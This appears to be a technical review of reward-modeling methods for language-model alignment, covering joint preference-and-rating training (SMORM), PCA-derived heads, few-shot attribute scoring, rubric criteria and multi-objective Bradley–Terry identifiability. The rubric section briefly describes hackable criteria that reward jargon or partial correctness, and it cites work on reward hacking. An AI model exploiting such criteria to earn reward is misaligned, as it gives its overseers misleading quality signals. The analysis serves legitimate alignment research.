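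The Bradley–Terry loss and the squared loss can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose the answers in each training pair differ by one unit in either clarity or detail, but not both. People prefer the clearer answer 90 percent of the time and the more detailed one 60 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss gives clarity a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and detail a weight of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The squared loss gives them weights of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If one answer is one unit clearer than another but five units less detailed, its advantage in clarity outweighs its disadvantage in detail under the Bradley–Terry weights (2.20 against 2.03) but not under the squared-loss weights (0.8 against 1.0).

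*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) established a convergence rate for Bradley–Terry reward models built on a language model's embeddings. This gives the preference loss a firmer theoretical basis, but the result doesn't cover a second head trained on ratings.

The proof of Theorem 1 treats the backbone as fixed. It also applies to two heads fitted separately to a frozen backbone, so it can't explain why training them together would help.

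### From score errors to preference errors

Lemma 1 connects the accuracy of scores to the accuracy of predicted preferences. Let P be the predicted probability that people prefer A to B, P* the true probability, and MSE the mean squared error of the scores. Then

average |P − P*| ≤ ¼ · √(2 · MSE)

The ¼ is the steepest slope of the logistic function, so an error of 1 in the gap between two scores changes the probability by at most 0.25. With an MSE of 0.25, the lemma limits the average error in the probability to 0.18.

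The 2 under the root in the lemma's formula is correct only if the errors on the two answers are uncorrelated. If A's score is 0.5 too low and B's is 0.5 too high, the MSE is 0.25 and the gap between the scores is off by 1, but the formula gives a maximum error of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. An easy fix is to replace the 2 with a 4, which makes the bound hold in every case.

The MSE is a poor guide to ranking because errors in the same direction cancel when two responses' scores are compared. If both scores are 0.5 too high, the MSE is 0.25 but the gap between them is exactly right. For the single-score head, the MSE isn't well defined, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the scores' zero point.

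### Whether extra labels always help

Theorem 2 is the claim that joint training gives both heads a lower MSE than training either one alone. The argument uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a dataset determines a model's parameters. Information from independent labels adds up:

information(joint) = information(preferences) + information(ratings)

More information reduces the variance of the estimated parameters. The MSE is approximately the resulting variance in the scores plus the noise in the labels, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the MSE must fall.

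Adding ratings to preference data reduces variance but can introduce bias. Suppose both datasets inform a single parameter, and the preferences alone provide 100 units of information, which gives a variance of 1/100, or 0.0100. Adding 50 units from the ratings reduces the variance to 1/150, or 0.0067. But if the value that best fits the ratings is 0.2 away from the one that best predicts preferences, the joint estimate moves a third of the way towards it. The resulting bias of 0.067 adds 0.0044 to the squared error, for a total of 0.0111, so joint training is worse than using preferences alone. If the two values differ by only 0.1, the total is 0.0078 and joint training is better.

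Enlarging both datasets reduces the variance but not the bias. The theorem sets the bias to zero on the assumption that the model has enough capacity and training, which amounts to assuming that the same backbone parameters are best for both tasks. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because different people or models labelled the preferences and the ratings, under different guidelines.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that attribute scores correlate positively with overall preference, but their proof doesn't depend on it. The proof squares the overlap between the two tasks, so a negative overlap counts as much as a positive one. By the same argument, even training the backbone to predict the number of commas in an answer would make it better at predicting preferences. The variance formula also assumes many more labels than parameters, but HelpSteer2 has about 100,000 ratings and the smallest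 backbone in these experiments has 2 billion parameters.

The theorems therefore make joint training look reasonable without showing that it works, and the case for SMORM depends on its experiments.

### Accuracy with both datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared SMORM with reward models trained on only one of its two datasets. These are the RewardBench scores.

| Backbone | Pairs and ratings | Preferences only | Ratings only | Joint: single score | Joint: mean attribute score |
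|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |

Joint training improved both heads in all four settings. The attribute head improved most with Mistral 7B and HelpSteer2, where its score rose from 66.0 to 79.9. Zhang and colleagues added a gating network to this model and compared the result with reward models of 70 and 340 billion parameters. With Gemma 2B, however, the attribute head scored only slightly higher than a preference-only model in one setting and lower in the other.

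The attribute head also improved on RM-Bench. With HelpSteer2 ratings, its score rose from 52.0 to 64.4 for Mistral and from 51.8 to 54.1 for Gemma. With UltraFeedback ratings, it rose from 57.2 to 62.6 for Mistral and from 50.2 to 55.1 for Gemma.

Chat and Safety account for 13.0 of the 13.9 points that Mistral gained in average RewardBench score with HelpSteer2. Chat rose from 71.8 to 94.4 and Safety from 54.3 to 83.6, while Chat Hard and Reasoning each rose by only 1.7 points. The preference pairs probably covered situations that are rare in HelpSteer2. If so, much of the gain came from the additional data, not from how the losses were combined.

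Preferences also passed on their weaknesses. In the two UltraFeedback settings, the attribute head's accuracy on Chat Hard fell:

| Backbone | Chat Hard: ratings only | Chat Hard: preferences only | Chat Hard: joint, mean attribute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 50.0 | 38.0 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.1 | 52.4 | 61.0 |

The joint model's accuracy lies between those of the two separately trained models. This result is inconsistent with Theorem 2, but would be expected if the two kinds of label move the backbone's weights in different directions during training.

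In other tests, Zhang and colleagues used Gemma 2B trained on HelpSteer2 ratings and 400,000 preference pairs. The single-score head scored 76.0 on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, compared with 72.1 for training on preferences alone. It also scored higher on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (83.2 against 73.4), and on MT-Bench, which uses longer conversations (73.4 against 71.2). An ensemble of three preference-trained reward models scored slightly higher still on MT-Bench, at 73.7.

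The strongest competitor in most of these comparisons was GRM, which trains a reward model to generate text as well as score it. SMORM's single-score head beat the best competing method on RewardBench by 0.3 to 1.5 points across the four settings. Sampling error at this accuracy is about 0.8 points. The competing methods had no ratings to learn from, and Zhang and colleagues took those methods' results from an earlier paper.

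Results in this range seem to vary a lot between training runs. With Mistral and the same 40,000 pairs, accuracy on Reasoning was 43.6 for the margin loss, 62.4 for the plain Bradley–Terry loss and 79.7 for a version that softens the labels slightly. Such small changes to the loss are unlikely to determine whether a model can recognise correct mathematics and code. The paper gives only one result for each setting, and repeated runs would be needed to show how much of SMORM's advantage is due to chance.

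Two other comparisons are missing. NVIDIA had already improved a reward model by training it on ratings and then on preferences, and ArmoRM fitted attribute scores to a frozen, preference-trained backbone. Both use the same two kinds of data as SMORM, so testing them on the same datasets would show whether minimising the losses at the same time matters.

### Pairs made from the ratings themselves

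One experiment separates the effect of the loss from the effect of extra data. Zhang and colleagues combined each answer's attribute ratings into a total and, in each pair, labelled the answer with the higher total as preferred. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on both the ratings and these pairs, which contain no new human or GPT judgements. The joint rows show the mean attribute score.

| Data | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
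|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | ratings only | 55.8 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 51.3 | 49.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | joint | 50.7 | 49.3 | 52.9 | 73.3 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| UltraFeedback | ratings only | 70.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| UltraFeedback | pairs only | 89.1 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 52.9 | not reported |
| UltraFeedback | joint | 90.2 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 54.4 |

The RewardBench score rose by 5.5 points with HelpSteer2 and 6.3 with UltraFeedback. Both gains are several times the sampling error of about one point. They are less than half of the 13.9 points that Mistral gained from the HelpSteer2 ratings and 40,000 new pairs, but this comparison is rough because the backbones differ.

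The scores for individual categories make the result less convincing. With HelpSteer2, most of the gain came from Reasoning, although NVIDIA had removed prompts containing code from the dataset. Accuracy on Chat, the easiest category, fell to chance. A reward model that can't recognise a good reply in ordinary conversation probably hasn't learned to check mathematics, so it may be relying on some surface feature that correct solutions in the benchmark happen to share.

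With UltraFeedback, Reasoning fell slightly and the gain came from Chat and Safety. Training only on the pairs already gave 89.1 on Chat, so the Bradley–Terry loss alone can explain the improvement there. The joint model beat the pairs-only model by 3.4 points overall, mainly because Safety rose from slightly below chance (45.2) to slightly above it (54.2).

The ratings-only models are also surprisingly weak. Ahrabian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a backbone half the size, on the same HelpSteer2 ratings and reached 78.6 on RewardBench. Poor training settings could explain the low scores, as could taking the plain mean of the attributes, which rewards complexity and verbosity. Scoring the ratings-only model by helpfulness alone would be a simple way to check the effect of averaging. Until someone repeats the test with a stronger baseline, we can't rule out that the added loss only made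 up for a poor training run.

There is nevertheless a good reason why pairs made from ratings could help. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study ratings that consist of two parts:

rating = quality of the answer + offset of the prompt

The offset in the ratings is the same for every answer to a prompt. It might come from a hard question or a strict annotator, and the model may be unable to predict it. Lee and colleagues compare regression on the ratings with regression on the difference between two ratings for the same prompt. Taking the difference cancels the offset.

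In an invented example, a very simple reward model predicts ratings from the amount of detail in an answer.

| Prompt | Answer | Detail | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Easy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hard | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard | 2 | 4 | 2 |

For both prompts, one more unit of detail raises the rating by 1. But a straight line fitted to all four ratings has a slope of −0.6, because the hard prompt has more detailed answers and lower ratings. Regression on the ratings would therefore rank the worse answer higher for both prompts. Regression on the rating differences between answers to the same prompt gives a slope of 1 and ranks the answers correctly.

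When the model comes from a finite set of candidates, Lee and colleagues' error bound for regression on ratings includes a term for such offsets that doesn't shrink with more data, while their bound for differences has no such term. For linear models, neither method is always better. The two answers to a prompt often have similar vectors, so their difference may contain little information and give a noisy estimate. If the offsets are small, regression on ratings can be more accurate. This fits the mixed results of earlier experiments that Lee and colleagues review, in which using pairs improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech quality but had no consistent advantage in Atari games.

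This theory explains the possible benefit better than Theorem 2 does, because it allows for a model that can't fit the ratings exactly. It is also consistent with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results, in which small reward models ordered answers to the same prompt slightly better when training ignored each prompt's average rating. It doesn't prove that SMORM works, because Lee and colleagues replace the ratings with the differences between them, whereas SMORM keeps the ratings and adds a Bradley–Terry loss.

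### When style outvotes correctness

Zhang and colleagues also tried to explain why multi-objective reward models do poorly on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's easy cases, the correct answer is the more detailed one. In normal cases, both answers have the same style, and in hard cases, the wrong answer is more detailed.

The paper compares ArmoRM and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, which both score several attributes, with seven reward models that it classes as single-score. On easy cases, the two multi-objective models scored 82.5 and 81.0, near the bottom of the others' range of 82.2 to 89.9. On normal cases, they scored 70.8 and 71.4, just below the others' range of 71.5 to 74.7. On hard cases, Nemotron's 56.1 was the highest score of all nine. Two models are not much evidence of a general weakness, especially as all nine were trained on different data.

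Their proposed explanation divides the gap between two answers' total scores into two parts:

total gap = gap in helpfulness, correctness and coherence + gap in complexity and verbosity

Complexity and verbosity describe style. If the style gap between two answers is larger than the correctness gap and has the opposite sign, style determines which answer scores higher. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on HelpSteer2 ratings alone and another on the same ratings together with 40,000 preference pairs. The table shows the average normalised difference between the correct and wrong answers' scores, with positive numbers favouring the correct answer.

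| Cases | Training | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | ratings only | −0.11 | −0.32 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Easy | joint | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Normal | ratings only | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Normal | joint | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hard | ratings only | 0.26 | 0.32 | −0.28 | −0.56 | 0.05 |
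| Hard | joint | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.30 | 0.33 |

The explanation fits the hard cases well. The ratings-only model gave the correct answers higher scores than the wrong ones for helpfulness and correctness, but lower scores for complexity and coherence. The five score differences add up to −0.21, so on average the wrong answer had the higher total score. After joint training, the differences add up to 1.00.

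In normal cases, individual pairs have large errors that the averages don't show. The two answers in a pair have the same style, so their complexity and verbosity scores should be nearly equal. For the ratings-only model, the variance of the complexity difference was 1.29, so the two scores typically differed by more than a full unit, far more than the average helpfulness advantage of 0.08. Joint training reduced the variance to 0.11 for complexity, and from 0.55 to 0.08 for verbosity. The variance for helpfulness fell much less, from 0.83 to 0.62, so style has less influence on the total after joint training.

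In the easy cases that the ratings-only model got wrong, its mistakes came from the helpfulness and correctness scores. On average, it rated the correct answer 0.76 lower than the wrong one for helpfulness and 0.87 lower for correctness, but 0.40 higher for complexity. This doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that detailed correct answers lose points for style. Style could have caused these errors only if the total had subtracted complexity, and SMORM-L adds it.

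In this table, joint training therefore most clearly improved the helpfulness and correctness scores themselves. This matches the toy example, in which training on preferences changed the scores for attributes whose weights aligned with those of the single-score head.

The joint model's verbosity scores, however, appear to be reversed. A verbosity score should be higher for the more detailed answer, so its difference should be positive in easy cases and negative in hard ones. The joint model's differences are −0.30 and 0.33 respectively. The ratings-only model's difference is 0.05 in both, which suggests that its verbosity score hardly responded to length. The joint model's reversed score acts as a bonus for shorter answers, which raises accuracy on hard cases, where it contributes a third of the total of 1.00. Benchmark accuracy can therefore improve even when an attribute score stops measuring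 the quality it is named after. If the numbers are correct, a developer who subtracted this score to get shorter replies would get longer ones.

### How much weight to give each loss

SMORM normally adds its two losses with equal weight. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the regression loss by 0.01, 0.1 and 10, training on 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2's ratings. With a multiplier of 0.1 or 1, both heads beat their separately trained counterparts on RewardBench. The attribute head scored slightly below the ratings-only model at 0.01, and the single-score head scored slightly below the preferences-only model at 10.

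Each head's own loss therefore seems to need some influence on the backbone. The drop at 10 also shows that extra labels can reduce accuracy when they have too much influence, contrary to the general claim of Theorem 2. Still, the method works at both 0.1 and 1, so it doesn't need careful tuning.

The best weight may depend on the rating scale. Stretching HelpSteer2's 0-to-4 scale to 0-to-10 would multiply every error by 2.5 and every squared error by 6.25, so a weight that works on one scale can be too high on a wider one.

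Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on GRM, and its score varied between about 45 and 65, always below that of the preferences-only model. They conclude that training a reward model to generate text makes it unstable. But elsewhere in the paper they use published GRM results in which three of four GRM versions beat the preferences-only model with Gemma 2B and the same number of pairs, and all four beat it with Mistral 7B. Their own GRM runs may have used less suitable settings.

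### Related work in 2026

No other team appears to have published a replication of SMORM in 2026, but two projects combine similar losses. Wang and colleagues, whose diffusion reward model can learn from either ratings or preferences, turn preferences into ratings. They give the preferred answer in each pair an artificial rating of 0.5 and the other answer −0.5, train the model to predict these ratings, and add a Bradley–Terry loss. The artificial ratings set a scale, which preferences alone don't, but the gap between the two answers is the same in every pair, however much better the preferred one is. Wang and colleagues separately train the version that learns from attribute ratings, so they don't test whether training on real ratings improves preference predictions, or the reverse.

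*Robometer* (2026) applies a design like SMORM's to robots. Its backbone processes an instruction and a video of a robot attempting the task. Separate heads, trained together, predict how far the robot has progressed, whether it has succeeded, and which of two attempts is better. Instead of the Bradley–Terry loss, the team uses a preference head that processes both videos at once. On tasks unlike those in training, this raised a measure of how well the rewards match real progress from 0.862 to 0.948, and a measure of ranking quality from 0.325 to 0.655. The advantage may not carry over to language, because NVIDIA's researchers thought that judging two text answers side by side was harder than scoring them separately. SMORM's experiments do not test this, because they always pair the regression loss with the Bradley–Terry loss.

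## Getting several scores without rating every attribute

SMORM makes better use of a small set of ratings but still needs ratings for every attribute it scores. Other methods try to derive separate scores from preferences, or have a language model judge an attribute from a few examples or a written description.

### Finding heads in preference data

In a single-score reward model, the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on w · z, where w is the head's weight vector and z is the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected answer's. Each pair in a preference dataset supplies one such difference vector. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the main principal components of these vectors as heads. They call the results Decomposed Reward Models.

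Principal component analysis subtracts the mean from the difference vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. A backbone that outputs 2,048 numbers has 2,048 components. Their signs are arbitrary, so each component provides two heads, one the negative of the other. Luo and colleagues used 50 components and their negatives, and trained neither the backbone nor the heads.

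Suppose a backbone outputs two numbers, one for detail and one for humour, and the differences between the answers in four pairs are (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). Both numbers have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 3. The first principal component is (0.71, 0.71), with a variance of 8, and the second is (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 2. The first head therefore adds detail and humour, and the second subtracts humour from detail. The backbone measures the two qualities separately, but both heads mix them because more detailed answers in this dataset also tend to be funnier.

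The method adapts the heads to a new user by giving each head a weight proportional to e^(−L), where L is the head's average Bradley–Terry loss on a few of the user's preferences. If the user prefers an answer with one unit less detail and three units more humour than the alternative, the vector of differences z is (−1, 3).

| Head | Direction | Score gap | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
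| Its negative | (−0.71, −0.71) | −1.41 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| Second component | (0.71, −0.71) | −2.83 | 2.89 | 0.03 |
| Its negative | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The weighted sum of the four directions is (−0.10, 0.53), so the user's reward model favours humour and slightly penalises detail.

Luo and colleagues justify using principal components by arguing that, for small score gaps, the best Bradley–Terry head is a component. Their derivation has an error. They assume that the difference vectors average to zero, which removes the information about what people prefer, and they do not determine the sign of a constant that equals −1/4. With the right sign, the only solution is a head whose weights are all zero.

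The components depend very little on the preference labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z, which doesn't change z's contribution to the spread around zero, so the labels affect the components only through the mean. The components mainly describe how answers differ, and most of the information about which differences are good has to come from the user's own examples.

Luo and colleagues extracted components from 550,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench and RPR, which tests user-friendliness, storytelling, creativity, scientific rigour and humour. The first two backbones in the table were already reward models, and the third was an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The random heads point in arbitrary directions but get their weights the same way.

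| Backbone | Test | One trained head | Random heads | Decomposed Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 2B | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |

These scores differ from ordinary RewardBench scores because the team fitted separate weights for each category, using 15 of its test pairs on RewardBench and 5 on RPR. The single trained head had no such fitting. The random heads, which measure the effect of this fitting, account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained with Gemma 2B on RPR. The principal components still beat random directions in every row, most clearly with Gemma 2 9B, so they capture something useful.

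It is harder to say what the heads capture. In Gemma 2B, one head had the highest accuracy of the first 100 on both humour and user-friendliness, and another had the highest on both storytelling and creativity. Luo and colleagues describe the heads as interpretable, but acknowledge that they didn't examine each one to find out which quality it measures. The method can adapt a reward model to a user, but it doesn't give developers a score they can safely label "correctness".

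*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) addresses the naming problem. A sparse autoencoder converts the backbone's vector into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. GPT-4o then describes what the texts that activate each feature have in common. One feature seems to respond to calculation and programming, and another to privacy and respect. These names are GPT-4o's guesses, but a modest number of human ratings would be enough to check them.

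### Rating by comparison with a few examples

Few-shot comparative regression scores answers on named attributes without any training, using ratings as examples in a prompt. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a language model the definition of one attribute, a prompt with its candidate answers, and five similar prompts whose answers people have already rated. The examples include every rating level, so they show the model what a 0 or a 4 looks like. The model scores all the candidate answers together, writing a short reason before each score, and repeats this for each attribute.

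For HelpSteer2, the examples came from a pool of 500 prompts with two answers each, or 5,000 ratings, about a twentieth of the full dataset. Adams and colleagues tested the method on 500 other prompts. They rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and defined target profiles, such as high helpfulness with low verbosity. The correct choice is the answer whose human ratings are closest to the target. In the bread dough example, answer A has rescaled ratings of 1 for helpfulness and 0.75 for verbosity, and B has 0.5 and 0. If the target is 1 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, A's distance is 0.75 and B's is 0.5, so B is correct.

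Five attributes with five rating levels each give 3,125 complete targets. This table shows the average accuracy over all of them. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer scored alone, no examples | 53.3 | 55.1 |
| Answers scored together, no examples | 54.4 | 55.3 |
| Answers scored together, five examples | 55.2 | 56.0 |

The gains from comparison and examples are small. Adams and colleagues treat such differences as statistically significant because the standard error across targets is below 0.1 points. But every target uses the same 500 prompts, so the results for different targets aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

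A larger language model helps much more. On a sample of 50 targets, with scores averaged over five attempts, accuracy was 59.0 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 68.4 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Describing the target in the prompt and asking each model to choose directly gave accuracies of only 52.0 and 57.2. Some of the remaining errors may come from the human ratings, since a small disagreement between annotators can change which answer is closest to a target.

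The method is slow because it needs a long prompt for every attribute, but developers can store the scores and reuse them for any target. Adams and colleagues suggest using it to produce training labels, which would limit the slow scoring to a single labelling run. They didn't compare the method with a multi-objective reward model trained on HelpSteer2, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a developer loses by using so few ratings.

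### Written criteria as labels

A developer can also describe an attribute in words and ask a language model whether an answer satisfies the description. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to do this using comments that people had already written. The comments came from HelpSteer3-Feedback, which has 40,821 prompts with two answers each and up to three comments per answer.

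The language model DeepSeek V3 turned each annotator's comment into yes-or-no criteria, such as "code readability: no", and quoted the words that supported each one. The team removed criteria whose quotations didn't match the comment and those that an answer only partly met, then kept only those where every other annotator had made a similar point about the same answer. This reduced 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the annotators' versions, with 1,414 different wordings. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted label in 88.9 percent of cases.

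The reward model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, reads a prompt, an answer and one criterion. Its score is log P(yes) − log P(no), so probabilities of 90 percent for "yes" and 10 percent for "no" give log 9, or about 2.2. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has a natural zero, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Adding an attribute requires only a new phrase in the prompt, whereas ArmoRM would need a new row of weights and ratings to fit it.

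Wang and colleagues compared this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences for similar prompts and answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained on one criterion, helpfulness | 79.9 | 85.3 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many criteria, tested on accuracy only | 81.9 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
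| Trained on many criteria, tested on one chosen for each category | 83.6 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

The researchers chose the criterion that best described each benchmark category, so their model had information that the Bradley–Terry model lacked. On JudgeBench, this choice accounts for 5.4 of the 7.4 points gained, and the other 2.0 could be due to chance, since the benchmark has only a few hundred questions. The result on RM-Bench's hard cases is more convincing. Even with accuracy as the only criterion, the model scored 15.4 points above the Bradley–Terry model when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. It scored lower on the easy cases, where a preference for elaborate style helps.

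RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness, so the team built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs on which three annotators agreed about a specific fault, such as repetition or missing information. The criteria model scored 91.6 on PrincipleBench, and the Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5. The criteria model did better on repetition (100 against 89.7) and clarity (90.6 against 84.4), but slightly worse on accuracy (89.4 against 91.5). A version that reasons before answering raised the JudgeBench score to 81.4 but scored only 83.8 on PrincipleBench, and it took over 10 seconds per task instead of less than 0.1. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness when judging something else.

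Criteria can also give existing preference pairs new labels. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a criterion for each pair of answers and choose the answer that better met it, and three other models checked the result. This produced 69,000 pairs, covering written answers, answers to questions about images, and generated images. The same two answers can have opposite labels under different criteria, so the reward model has to use the criterion to predict the label.

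### How criteria fail

Writing good criteria is difficult even for people. When three doctoral students wrote criteria for Jin and colleagues' benchmark, the team discarded 23 percent of the items because the criteria were invalid. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, distinguish nine ways a list of criteria, or rubric, can fail. The table explains six of them, based on the definitions in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), with invented examples for the bread dough question.

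| Failure | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The explanation is good" | graders will interpret it differently |
| Not atomic | "Covers yeast and gluten briefly" | an answer may meet only part of it |
| Ungrounded | "Gives the right resting time" | the grader doesn't know the right time |
| Missing | nothing about why gluten matters | an answer can leave this out at no cost |
| Redundant | "Mentions gluten" and "Discusses gluten" | one point counts twice |
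| Hackable | "Uses at least five baking terms" | jargon earns points without explaining anything |

In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a machine-written checklist covered only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer that did this but got another fact wrong still received full marks.

Such faults can make judging with criteria less accurate than judging without them. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B to choose the best answers in RewardBench 2. Its accuracy fell from 57.0 to 50.6 when it first wrote criteria for each prompt and then applied them. Criteria from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, left average accuracy at 57.0, but only because a gain on precise instructions (30.0 to 41.1) offset a drop on safety (69.6 to 53.4).

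Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify a sample of the failures. It attributed 34.2 percent to missing criteria and 24.1 percent to misaligned or overly rigid ones. These shares are uncertain, because language models aren't good at this kind of diagnosis. When Aich and colleagues inserted known faults into lists of criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 identified the fault, or its absence, in 56.7 percent of cases. It often wrongly diagnosed misalignment and recognised only 18 percent of the sound lists as sound.

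Criteria are probably missing because the model writes them before it is given the answers, so it has no information about which differences will matter. The criteria in *RLBFF* come from comments on actual answers, which may partly explain why they work better. Yue and colleagues address this by writing one guide for each domain, using 100 labelled comparisons to develop and select it. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 57.0 to 70.5.

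Developers also have to decide how much weight to give each criterion. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written lists gave more weight to less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5, playing a panel of five experts, judged which criteria were essential, so the finding shows that human experts and a language model disagreed, and the human experts may have been right.

Even with sound criteria and weights, the grader can make mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures graders' accuracy against medical experts' pass-or-fail verdicts, weighting passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.9. Combining three strong graders by unanimous agreement gave 80.5, so their errors probably overlap.

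### What comparisons alone can reveal

All these methods add information to the preferences, whether a user's examples, a pool of ratings or a written criterion. They need it because forced choices between two answers reveal only the average preference when annotators are anonymous, as *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves. An even split could mean that people hold firm but opposing views, that everyone is unsure, or that nobody considers the answers comparable.

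Two changes to the annotation process can distinguish these cases. One is to ask some annotators the same question twice. In all three cases, two annotators will disagree half the time, but people with firm views will give the same answer both times, while undecided people will contradict themselves half the time. The other is to let annotators abstain, which shows how many have no preference to report. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and their proof assumes that only a person's stable views link their two responses. If annotators remember and repeat their first response, disagreement will look more persistent than it is.

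Neither change separates the attributes behind a preference. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, proposed a multi-objective Bradley–Terry model that tries to do this. Annotators can say that the first answer is better, that the second is better, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable because each is better in a different way. Each response has a score, and its probability is proportional to e^score:

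- first better: S / 2
- second better: −S / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ · √d · SD + β

Here d is the number of attributes. S is the sum of the differences between the two answers' attribute scores, and SD is the standard deviation of those differences, which is large when the attributes conflict. The constants α and β describe how readily a person calls answers equal or incomparable, and γ describes how sensitive the person is to conflict. With one attribute and only the first two responses, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

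The next table shows the probabilities for two attributes when α and γ are 0.5 and β is 0.

| Attribute differences | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (2, −2) | 13% | 13% | 21% | 53% |

A forced choice would produce an even split in both of the last two rows. The extra responses distinguish a pair of equally good answers from a pair with opposite strengths.

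Drago and colleagues then ask how much of the attribute scores such responses can determine, given unlimited data. They assume that people respond according to the model, that the number of attributes is known, and that each attribute score is a weighted sum of known features, like a head on a frozen backbone. The comparisons must also include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct difference vectors for k features, which is about 8.4 million for a backbone that outputs 4,096 numbers. At least one of these vectors must appear at a second size so that β can be separated from the effect of conflict.

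Under these assumptions, the responses determine α, β and the sum of the attribute scores (up to a constant, since only differences matter). They determine the conflict between attributes only up to an unknown scale, because a larger γ has the same effect as larger conflicts. What else remains unknown depends on the number of attributes:

- With one attribute, nothing else is unknown.
- With two, the responses determine the pair of scores but not which score belongs to which attribute.
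- With three or more, infinitely many different sets of attribute scores fit the responses equally well.

The last result follows from the formula, which uses only the sum and the standard deviation of the differences. With three attributes, the differences (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) both have a sum of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so they produce the same responses. The answer is better on one attribute in both cases, but it is worse on the other two in the first case, and worse on one and equal on the other in the second.

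This limits what a policy can learn from the recovered scores. A policy that maximizes the unweighted sum of the recovered scores also maximizes the unweighted sum of the true ones. With two attributes, a policy that is optimal for some weighting of the recovered scores is also optimal for some weighting of the true scores, though not necessarily the same one. With three, this holds only approximately when the weights are far from equal, and with more than three there is no guarantee for such weights.

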